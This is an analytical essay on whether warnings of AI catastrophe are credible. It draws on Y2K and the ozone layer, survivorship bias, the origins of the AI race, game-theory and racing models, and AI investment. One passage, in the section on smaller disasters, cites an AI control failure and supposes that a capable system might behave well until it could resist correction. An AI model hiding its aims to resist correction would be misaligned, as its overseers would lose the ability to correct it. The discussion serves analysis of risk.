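If preparation prevented the disaster, places that prepared less should have suffered more. The economist John Quiggin made this comparison in a 2005 article. The table combines evidence from Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, with the committee's findings:

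| Place or group | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $100 billion | Hundreds of faults, none seriously disruptive |
| Australia | About A$12 billion, by official estimate | In the first hour, nothing worse than a misdated ticket machine on a bus |
| Italy | Official body first met in February 1999; work only on critical systems | No serious disruption |
| Eastern Europe and poorer countries | Almost none | No serious disruption |
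| Small firms and schools that had not prepared | Little or none | Few problems, if any |

In September 1999 the Senate committee was particularly worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. After the date change, the committee called the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that other countries had done more work in the last two months than anyone realized, that multinational companies had fixed their own foreign sites, and that many operators had extra staff on hand or switched to manual controls. Others argued that these countries depended less on computers or borrowed American tools and experience.

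Quiggin finds it absurd to argue that a rich country like Italy avoided Y2K failures because it relied less on computers. He adds that, on the standard account of the bug, countries with older systems should have had more trouble. He also asks why Australia didn't borrow American fixes if doing so worked so well.

The comparison has weaknesses. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports that the tiny sum often quoted as the Italian government's spending covered only the running costs of a coordinating body. Officials also had little reason to report faults, and 32 countries told an international monitoring center that they had none, although reliable news services had reported some. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that an Italian court system erased its 1999 data, that 15 percent of small businesses in France had malfunctions, and that 5 percent of private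 firms in Britain, which had prepared heavily, had problems. The French and British figures cover different kinds of firms, but they hint that preparation helped with small faults, though not that it prevented a collapse.

Evidence from before 1 January 2000 also suggested that the Y2K forecasts were too pessimistic. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began handling dates in the following year. Quiggin says that no critical system failed that year, and he argues that the best estimate of critical failures for 2000 was therefore zero. His conclusion is a little too strong, because many organizations had already repaired their systems. But some poorly prepared organizations had also started their 2000 financial year without trouble. In late 1999, the predicted failure rate for embedded chips also fell after testing, from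 2 or 3 percent to 0.001 percent.

The forecasts of social collapse were therefore almost certainly wrong. A narrower forecast, that old software in large organizations would make damaging errors unless someone fixed it, was at least partly right. When Quiggin revisited the dispute 25 years later in *Y2K*, an engineer who had worked on laboratory systems replied that his team had found faults affecting companies that tested samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Nobody knows how much harm such faults would have done before anyone fixed them, because the organizations most at risk prepared most thoroughly.

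Quiggin points out that this uncertainty suited the people who recommended full repairs, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Those who recommended waiting risked being blamed for any failure. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compares the spending to fire insurance, which isn't wasted just because there is no fire. That comparison can justify reasonable spending on precautions, but it doesn't show that serious failures were likely.

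### How many forecasts really failed?

None of the four predicted disasters has happened, but that doesn't make all four forecasts failures. The ozone warning identified a real danger, and people heeded it. The main decline in *The Limits to Growth* isn't yet overdue. *The Population Bomb* was wrong. The year-2000 prediction of collapse was wrong too, though it is still undecided how much damage repairs prevented in large organizations. Without the undecided questions, the count is two false alarms and one real danger. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so the proportion can't be applied to AI, but it shows how much the apparent record depends on how the forecasts are classified.

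Landau-Taylor's history has the same problem. He includes pollution among the apocalypses that never arrived, but he also says that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced CFCs. This is evidence, as he argues, that industrial societies can solve such problems, but governments had to order much of the work.

Warnings that people heeded should count against AI pessimism for some purposes but not others. A forecaster estimating whether an AI catastrophe will occur should include the ozone case, because it shows that people sometimes act in time. A government deciding whether to take precautions shouldn't treat the ozone warning as a false alarm, because each success would then become a reason to ignore the next warning.

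### What survivors can observe

Forecasts of human extinction pose another problem, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) explains this selection effect with a simple model. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe during some past period and Q the probability that humans, or the line of evolution leading to them, survive it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that survivors have such a catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ), which is lower than P unless survival is certain.

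Suppose 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets suffer a catastrophe, and observers survive on only 50 of those 500. Observers then remain on 550 planets, of which only 50, or 9 percent, have a catastrophe in their past, although the true rate was 50 percent. If nobody ever survived such a catastrophe, no observer would find one in their planet's history, however common it was.

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence counts as evidence or should be assumed from the start. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) discusses this dispute in connection with the origin of life. Suppose one theory implies that civilizations always survive the invention of nuclear weapons, and another implies that only one in ten does. Our survival favors the first theory by ten to one if it counts as ordinary evidence, but favors neither if we have to assume it from the start. Even if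 it does count, surviving nuclear weapons is only indirect evidence about AI, which may be dangerous for different reasons.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes a way around the bias for cosmic disasters, and it counts annihilation by hostile robots from space among them. But a limit on how often such disasters strike planets wouldn't help us much in estimating the risk from a technology that people are building for the first time.

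Survivorship bias doesn't excuse Ehrlich's failed forecast, however, because billions of people would still have been alive to record the famine if hundreds of millions had starved. The same is true of a collapse in industrial output or a worldwide computer failure. The bias means that we can't refute forecasts of extinction simply by pointing out that humanity has survived so far, but it is a much weaker defense of forecasts that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

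### Choosing what to compare AI with

Even without this bias, what we conclude from the historical record depends on what we compare AI with. Apocalyptic movements have always been wrong about the end of the world, so a critic who puts AI pessimists among them will start with a probability of catastrophe close to zero. But this comparison groups people by how they talk and behave, which may help us judge their reliability but doesn't show how dangerous a machine is. The critics also disagree about who belongs in the group. Recht treats AI pessimism as a new form of millenarianism, while Landau-Taylor leaves out the religious millenarians because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia.

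Environmental models have a mixed record, since the ozone scientists were right and *The Limits to Growth* remains unresolved. A 1932 forecast about weapons was right about a coming disaster but greatly exaggerated it. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. Politicians had already tried disarmament treaties and the League of Nations, but war came anyway. Bombers destroyed whole cities, yet civilization survived. By Landau-Taylor's estimate, the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War.

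Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which leads to a mild forecast, while pessimists compare it with the arrival of modern humans, which leads to a grim one. A forecaster could average these comparisons, but would first have to weight them, which mostly means deciding what AI is like.

The reasons the earlier cases turned out as they did are more useful than a list of old forecasts. Most year-2000 faults were harmless because someone could repair them after they appeared, an approach Quiggin calls "fix on failure". CFCs needed action in advance because they stay in the atmosphere for decades. Much of the argument about AI is over whether people could still correct a powerful system after it failed, which a list of forecasts can't show.

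### Counting smaller disasters

Smaller disasters and near-misses are more reliable evidence because people survive to count them. In the 1,000-planet example, if 99 percent of planets survived the event instead of 10 percent, 49.7 percent of surviving planets would have it in their history, close to the true rate of 50 percent.

For both ozone and the year-2000 problem, smaller early events roughly indicated how serious the threat was. Computers passed several supposedly dangerous dates in 1999 without serious trouble, and then did the same on January 1, 2000. But scientists observed severe ozone loss over Antarctica in the mid-1980s, well before the worldwide losses in the simulation would have occurred.

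AI has already failed this kind of early test in some ways, and after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 it would be a mistake to dismiss the danger as another year-2000 scare. But the incident killed nobody, and it is much better evidence that control can fail than that a failure would kill a large part of humanity. If pessimists are right that a capable system would behave well until it could resist correction, small failures are also a poor guide to how dangerous such a system is. A long period without incidents would then be less reassuring for AI than it was for computer dates in 1999.

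## Do warnings about powerful AI speed up the race to build it?

In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the development of AGI. Altman was partly teasing, because Yudkowsky had spent over two decades warning people about the danger (TIME, 2023). But several critics of AI pessimism make the same charge seriously.

Some people argue that warnings of extinction can make a catastrophe more likely. These warnings also make AI sound powerful, so some listeners decide that somebody will build it whatever they do, and that they had better get there before someone less careful. When several groups decide this, each has to hurry to stay ahead of the others, and they cut back on safety work because it takes time.

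In 2011, a year after he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, Shane Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century and that too few people were aware of it. But he also worried that if large companies or governments became aware of it and secretly panicked, they might start an arms race.

A warning about powerful AI can speed up the race only through people who accept just part of it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes two groups of experts who largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will get. One group expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate the world, which is a reason to race. The other group, which includes Yudkowsky, sees no reason to race because it expects the builders to lose control and die with everyone else. Yudkowsky's warnings could encourage a race only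 among people who believed him about AI's power but thought he was wrong about control, or thought they could control AI better than their rivals.

### How the AI companies began

In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a harsh critic of the pessimists, argues that the pessimists did more than anyone else to start the race. In 2006 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI, with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010, shortly before they founded DeepMind. Hassabis then asked Thiel for money, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers AI by far the biggest risk of the century, invested the following year. Torres adds that Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced Tallinn that AGI could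 be dangerous. Tallinn also led the first large funding round for Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

We know more about how OpenAI began, because many of its founders' emails came out in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk feared that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". According to a reader's comment on *OpenAI email archives*, Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI, and both met him in 2015.

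Altman meant the new organization to be careful, and in an email OpenAI later published, he proposed that its bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. But competition with DeepMind began at once. On the day of the launch, in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to all OpenAI's staff, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success was growing every year and would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He thought it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and urged them to redouble their efforts to hire the best people in the world.

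Here a forecast did make people work faster, though Musk was predicting that a rival would succeed, not that humanity would go extinct. The emails are good evidence that some founders entered the race because they feared who else might win it. They are much weaker evidence that haste reduced safety, because they show the founders hurrying to recruit, not dropping precautions, and nothing the founders had in 2016 was very dangerous.

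In the version of his remark about Yudkowsky that Torres quotes, Altman credits him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Some of that influence may have come from Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for AI rather than his warnings. He once wanted to speed up AI development, and the topics of a mailing list he started in 2001 included strategies to accelerate the "Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself.

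People worried about AI may also have sped up its development through safety research. In the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano began developing reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI behave as people want. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers people would rate highly. The method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that ChatGPT's success then helped set off a furious race. He fears that many of the people working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong. He accepts that their work reduces some dangers, so its overall effect depends on whether better-behaved systems are worth having less time to prepare for more powerful ones.

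### Washington, China and the missile gap

During the Cold War, the United States acted on a false belief that its rival was ahead, and probably helped make that belief true. In the late 1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had persuaded American intelligence analysts that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers for such missiles, and that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's government still went ahead with a large buildup, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The American buildup was probably one reason, along with the Soviet Union's retreat in the Cuban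 missile crisis and its own military ambitions.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could be dangerous in AI too, for instance by encouraging people to cut corners. They treated these risks separately from those of an actual race. But they acknowledged that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

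Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarizes a longer history of this rhetoric that Ó hÉigeartaigh has since worked on. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main national AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. China's government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Its five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" toward general AI. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly want to build AGI, although they have far less money than their American rivals. Chinese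 competition is therefore more real than the missile gap was, but China is probably not racing toward AGI in the way many Americans imagine.

The best-known call for such a race is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that AI would determine which countries held military power, that the Chinese Communist Party would soon realize this, and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and electrical infrastructure. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

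That sequence is consistent with Aschenbrenner having influenced Washington, but officials there were already worried about China. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared, and the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Some of the people behind those restrictions had links to AI pessimism, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Critics therefore have a better case that worried experts shaped policy over several years than that a single essay did.

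Some people who reject the idea that AGI is near also use race rhetoric. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet the administration's 2025 AI plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Companies were using the race as an argument against regulation much earlier. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Such rhetoric can provoke a reaction whether or not it mentions AGI. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that the opening of the 2025 plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

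### A game with two developers

A simple game shows when a belief in a race could create one. Two developers each decide whether to go slowly, testing their systems properly, or to race. In each cell of the table, the first number is what developer A gets and the second is what B gets:

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A thinks B will race with probability q. On average, going slowly is worth 4(1 − q) to A and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q, so going slowly is better only if q is below one third. If A puts the chance at 20 percent, going slowly is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. But if someone persuades A that the chance is 40 percent, going slowly is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. B reasons the same way, and each developer now has good reason to expect the other to race.

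In this game, a forecast that both developers will go slowly can come true, and so can a forecast that both will race, much as in the earlier example of the frightened officials. Both developers would prefer that they both go slowly, but either will race if it does not trust the other to do so. A prominent prediction that a race is unavoidable could therefore be self-fulfilling, and it would leave each developer with half of what it could have had.

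Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market or the world. Going slowly is still worth 4(1 − q), but racing is worth 5(1 − q) + 2q, which is always more. Each developer races even if it is sure that the other will go slowly, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Forecasts didn't cause this race, so someone who predicted it would be accurate and could not have prevented it by keeping quiet.

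Warnings may also affect the payoffs. If a warning mainly convinces developers that AI brings enormous power, it makes racing alone look more valuable. Raising that payoff from 3 to 3.5 lowers the threshold from one third to one fifth, so a weaker suspicion that the rival will race is enough to start a race. At 4 or more, racing is better however much the developers trust each other. But a warning can also convince developers that rushed systems are dangerous to the people who build them. If this lowers the payoff for racing alone to 2 and the payoff when both race to 1, going slowly is better if the chance that the rival will race is below two thirds. And if both developers believe that a rushed system would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky does, racing is worth nothing to either of them.

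The dispute over AI warnings is therefore largely about which game companies and governments are playing, and which part of the warning they believe. Critics who blame the pessimists for the race must show either that companies and governments are playing the first game or that the pessimists turned it into the second. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* comes close to saying that the pessimists changed the game when it claims that the promise of a decisive advantage fuels the arms race. People who think competition made the race inevitable are describing the second game.

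### Racing to the precipice

In the two-developer game, each developer either races or doesn't, but real companies can cut safety by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety they would give up. Each of n teams has some ability to build AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

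Armstrong and colleagues first suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival succeed is worth se. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes its AI more dangerous, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). For two bitter enemies (n = 2, e = 1) with μ = 1, this gives a safety level of 0.5 and a disaster half the time. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

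If each team knows only its own ability, weaker teams take greater risks. In the same example, a team with an ability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3.

When every team's ability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below the leader's by more than that lead. The leader therefore cuts its safety until overtaking it would be too dangerous to be worthwhile, which happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is only 0.3. Close races are the most dangerous because they leave the leader the least room to be careful.

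Applying their formulas to a case where ability matters fairly strongly (μ = 2) gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more hostility and more information all make disaster more likely here. For other values, adding teams can make disaster less likely. This happens when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team that took risks. When ability and hostility are both low, public information can be safer than private information, though it is always safest for teams to have no information.

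The result about information means that even an accurate forecast could reduce safety, if the leader learns from it how small its lead is. *AI 2027* could have this effect, since in its scenario a Chinese company is only months behind an American one. A false report could do more damage. In the model, a leader with a true lead of 0.8 who believed it was 0.2 would cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.2. The United States made a similar mistake when it built missiles to close a gap that did not exist.

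In 2016 OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any single bad actor in check. In the model, by contrast, several evenly matched teams are the worst case. But Brockman was worried about misuse, and the model covers accidents. In the model, a rival's success is bad for a team only because the teams are hostile to each other, so someone who expects the winner to become a dictator could reasonably prefer a more dangerous race with several contenders.

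The model also leaves out much of what warnings might do. Its teams have already decided to compete, and they know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, so warnings cannot make them more careful. The model also does not cover when AI arrives, although critics of the pessimists often complain about the effect of warnings on timing.

### Would the race have happened anyway?

Defenders of the pessimists can point to other causes of the race. The chips used to train modern AI systems grew out of those made for video games, and computing became cheaper regardless of what anyone wrote about extinction. Large companies wanted AI before OpenAI had produced anything. In February 2016, Brockman listed the salaries OpenAI had to compete with, which included pay or offers of more than half a million dollars a year from Facebook, Google and Apple. In October 2022, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that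 it release a language model people could run on their own computers before Stability, a rival company, or anyone else released one. His email, reproduced on Willison's blog, shows ordinary commercial rivalry and no sign of fear about who would control AGI. He argued that the release would discourage similar ones and make it harder for new competitors to raise money.

States also had their own reasons to pursue advanced AI. China's leaders announced in 2017 that they wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, mainly for economic and strategic reasons. The American government would probably have responded even if it had never heard of Yudkowsky.

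All this makes it likely that there would be a race even without the pessimists, though Torres considers it plausible that there would not. It is weaker evidence against Torres's other claim, that DeepMind might not have started when it did. Support from worried people probably mattered most around 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously. The $1.85 million was a small sum, and someone else might have provided it later, but a delay of even a few years could have given safety researchers more time. That time might have been useless if they had spent it studying kinds of AI that nobody went on to build.

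Nobody can observe what would have happened if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had kept quiet. Critics think the race would have been slower. Some of the pessimists' defenders think it would have been led by financial firms or technology companies that had never thought about safety. The founders' own accounts are not enough to settle the question, since a founder may not know what would have happened without him, and people who build AI have an interest in saying that they did it to protect humanity. Private emails from the time are more trustworthy than later speeches, but Altman also wrote his to win Musk's support.

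Company histories also leave out anyone the warnings kept away. Legg often talked to DeepMind job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, according to TIME's profile of him. One of them, Lila Ibrahim, came away worried about her children's future but still became the company's chief operating officer. A talented researcher who heard the same warning and chose another career would have slowed the race slightly.

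There is fairly good evidence that fear of AI brought some people and money into the race and shaped how the companies saw their purpose. The evidence is much weaker on whether powerful AI will arrive significantly sooner as a result, and weaker still on whether these companies are less careful than the ones that would otherwise have taken their place.

### What a call to slow down implies

Anthropic's call in 2026 for slower AI development worldwide does not show which game the developers are in, because in both games they do better if everyone goes slowly than if everyone races. A developer that trusted its rival to go slowly would do the same in the first game without being forced to, but in the second it would have a reason to break an agreement after signing it. The brief pauses that some companies announced in 2026 do not show which game it is either, because a short delay after an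 accident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead.

An agreement could still work in the second game if it punished cheating. Suppose a developer that races loses 2 points if inspectors catch it. If inspectors always catch cheaters, going slowly is better unless the rival is certain to race. If they catch cheaters three quarters of the time, going slowly is better if the rival is less than 50 percent likely to race. If they catch cheaters half the time or less, racing is always at least as good as going slowly.

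Inspection has a drawback in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because inspectors might reveal how close the teams are. The researchers also recognize that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach an agreement. Inspectors could perhaps confirm that each company was taking precautions without publishing how capable its systems were, though tests of dangerous abilities would reveal some of that information. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

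If inspection is imperfect, a developer's choice again depends on what it expects its rival to do, even in the game where racing used to be the better choice regardless. If inspectors catch three quarters of cheaters, a developer that sees a 30 percent chance of its rival cheating will keep the agreement, but it will break the agreement if it comes to believe the chance is 60 percent.

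## How do expectations about AI steer investment?

A company can compete to build advanced AI only if someone pays for its chips, and investors pay because of what they expect AI to earn years from now. If they expect high earnings, the company can buy more computing power and build a better system, which makes the expectation look right. A forecast of powerful AI can therefore help make it happen even if no developer fears a rival.

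Sociologists noticed this pattern long before the AI boom. In the 1990s Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology turns into a requirement. Researchers say that something valuable might be possible. Funders who believe them set aside money and staff, and the researchers then have to deliver what they had only called possible. Other organizations see this and join in to avoid being left behind. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente reviewed such research and argued that shared expectations help create a technology by attracting money and coordinating people who may never meet. They also noted that inflated promises often end in disappointment, which can damage a whole field.

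Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that steered investment. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. Each new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software from different companies, and no supplier wants to be ready years before the others. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that listed what each kind of supplier had to achieve, and by when, to keep up the pace. Moore came to describe his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

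But the roadmaps worked only where physics allowed. Chip makers also expected clock speeds to keep climbing, but in the mid-2000s they nearly stopped rising because the chips ran too hot. Shared expectations can determine which feasible technologies people build first, and how soon, but they can't make an impossible technology feasible. If AI that outperforms people at everything is possible, investment will probably bring it sooner.

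### Spending now, income later

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). That was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, and only Microsoft generated enough to cover its own spending. Finance.ua's Russian summary of a Financial Times report puts the 2026 total for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet at up to $740 billion.

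AI already brings in a lot of revenue. Companies worldwide spent $167.7 billion on cloud computing in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier, and about a third of that went to AI-specific services (TelecomTV, *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). These figures overlap because Anthropic pays much of its revenue to cloud companies.

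A third of the cloud market is about $56 billion a quarter, or roughly 25 percent of what the five companies spent. That comparison is a little unfair, since a data center earns money for years after they pay for it. But if the equipment lasts five years and spending stays at its present level, depreciation will eventually equal spending, and AI cloud revenue would have to quadruple to cover it, before anyone pays for electricity. At 55 percent growth a year, that would take a little over three years. The estimate is rough, because buildings outlast chips, some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, and AI also brings in subscription and advertising revenue.

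The companies fund most of their AI spending with current income from advertising, shopping and software, but they are spending because they expect AI to bring in income later. Sometimes that expectation is vague. In April 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta did not have "a very precise plan" for developing each of its AI products, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). On the same day, Meta raised its planned spending for the year to as much as $145 billion.

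Anthropic depends on future income more directly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that the company has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Mowshowitz puts its commitments closer to $800 billion. Its revenue over the previous 12 months was $35 billion. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the offer price valued it at around $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

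Some investment in AI also returns to the investors as revenue. *From record IPO to market surge* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $26 billion alongside its public offering from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. Anthropic buys computing power from several of these companies, so they are partly financing their own sales. Such deals can make demand for chips look stronger than outside customers' spending would justify, although Anthropic does have outside customers who pay for its chatbot, Claude.

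### How confidence feeds on itself

Suppose every $100 billion of AI investment produces results impressive enough to attract another $60 billion. That $60 billion then attracts $36 billion, and so on, until the first $100 billion has led to $250 billion in total. If each $100 billion attracted more than $100 billion, investment would keep growing until it ran into a shortage of money, chips or electricity. Forecasts add to this loop when suppliers plan around them. The German investor article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, forecast in August that the five largest cloud companies would invest about $1.3 trillion in 2027. Nvidia wants its customers to believe this forecast, and factory owners who also believe it will build the capacity that makes that investment possible.

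The same loop can also reduce investment. In the same example, a loss of confidence that initially removes $100 billion eventually removes $250 billion. AI research went through this after 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that the field had failed to deliver on its promises, and Britain cut most of its funding for AI. The cuts slowed progress, which seemed to confirm his assessment.

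Investors showed signs of doubt in November 2026. In a Bank of America survey reported by PYMNTS, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to increase capital spending. Customers were more confident. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies that summer, and none planned to cut their AI budget. Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

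A boom raises the odds of catastrophe if it brings very capable AI sooner and leaves less time to learn how to control it. The median LEAP expert's estimates of the risk for 2100 are 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. On these estimates, a boom that shifts ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 points to the risk. A crash would lower the risk, but perhaps by less than the estimates suggest. The chips would still exist, and less careful buyers might get them cheaply. Companies short of money might also dismiss their safety researchers first. The experts were not asked to consider progress that was slow only because the money had run out.

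### What interest rates can reveal

If investors expected AI to transform the world, they should be saving less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that people who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, as do people who expect to be dead by then. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract lenders.

The standard formula is r = ρ + σg. Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how heavily people discount the future, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how much people dislike having their consumption vary over time. A yearly risk of extinction counts as part of ρ, because a lender who may not live to spend the money wants more for lending it. The table assumes 1 percent for ordinary impatience and "log utility", which means σ = 1:

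| Outlook | Growth | Yearly risk of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Moderately faster growth | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| Ordinary growth with a risk of extinction | 2% | 2% | about 5% |
| Very fast growth | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Very fast growth with a risk of extinction | 10% | 2% | about 13% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0% | 31% |

A real interest rate of 11 percent would be strong evidence that investors expect something dramatic, because real rates never rose above 5 percent in the data that Chow and colleagues studied. But a rate of 5 percent could mean that investors expect either moderately faster growth or a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction. Interest rates can therefore show whether investors expect dramatic or slow change, but not whether they expect a dramatic change to be good or bad.

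At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. But an investor who expected AI to cause human extinction could collect only if other investors changed their minds before it happened.

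Investors would have to be quite frightened of AI before their fear showed in interest rates. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is about 1 percent a year, which would add about one percentage point to rates if every investor shared it. The median LEAP expert's 2 percent by 2050 is less than 0.1 percent a year. Even if all of that were extinction risk, the effect on rates would be too small to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements. Low rates therefore suggest that investors don't widely expect near-term doom, but they could still believe the danger is small and real.

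If investors came to share Hubinger's fear, borrowing would become more expensive for everyone, including companies that build data centers. A forecast of doom might therefore slow AI down if investors fully believed it.

Some evidence from individuals suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence about extinction risk and interest rates.

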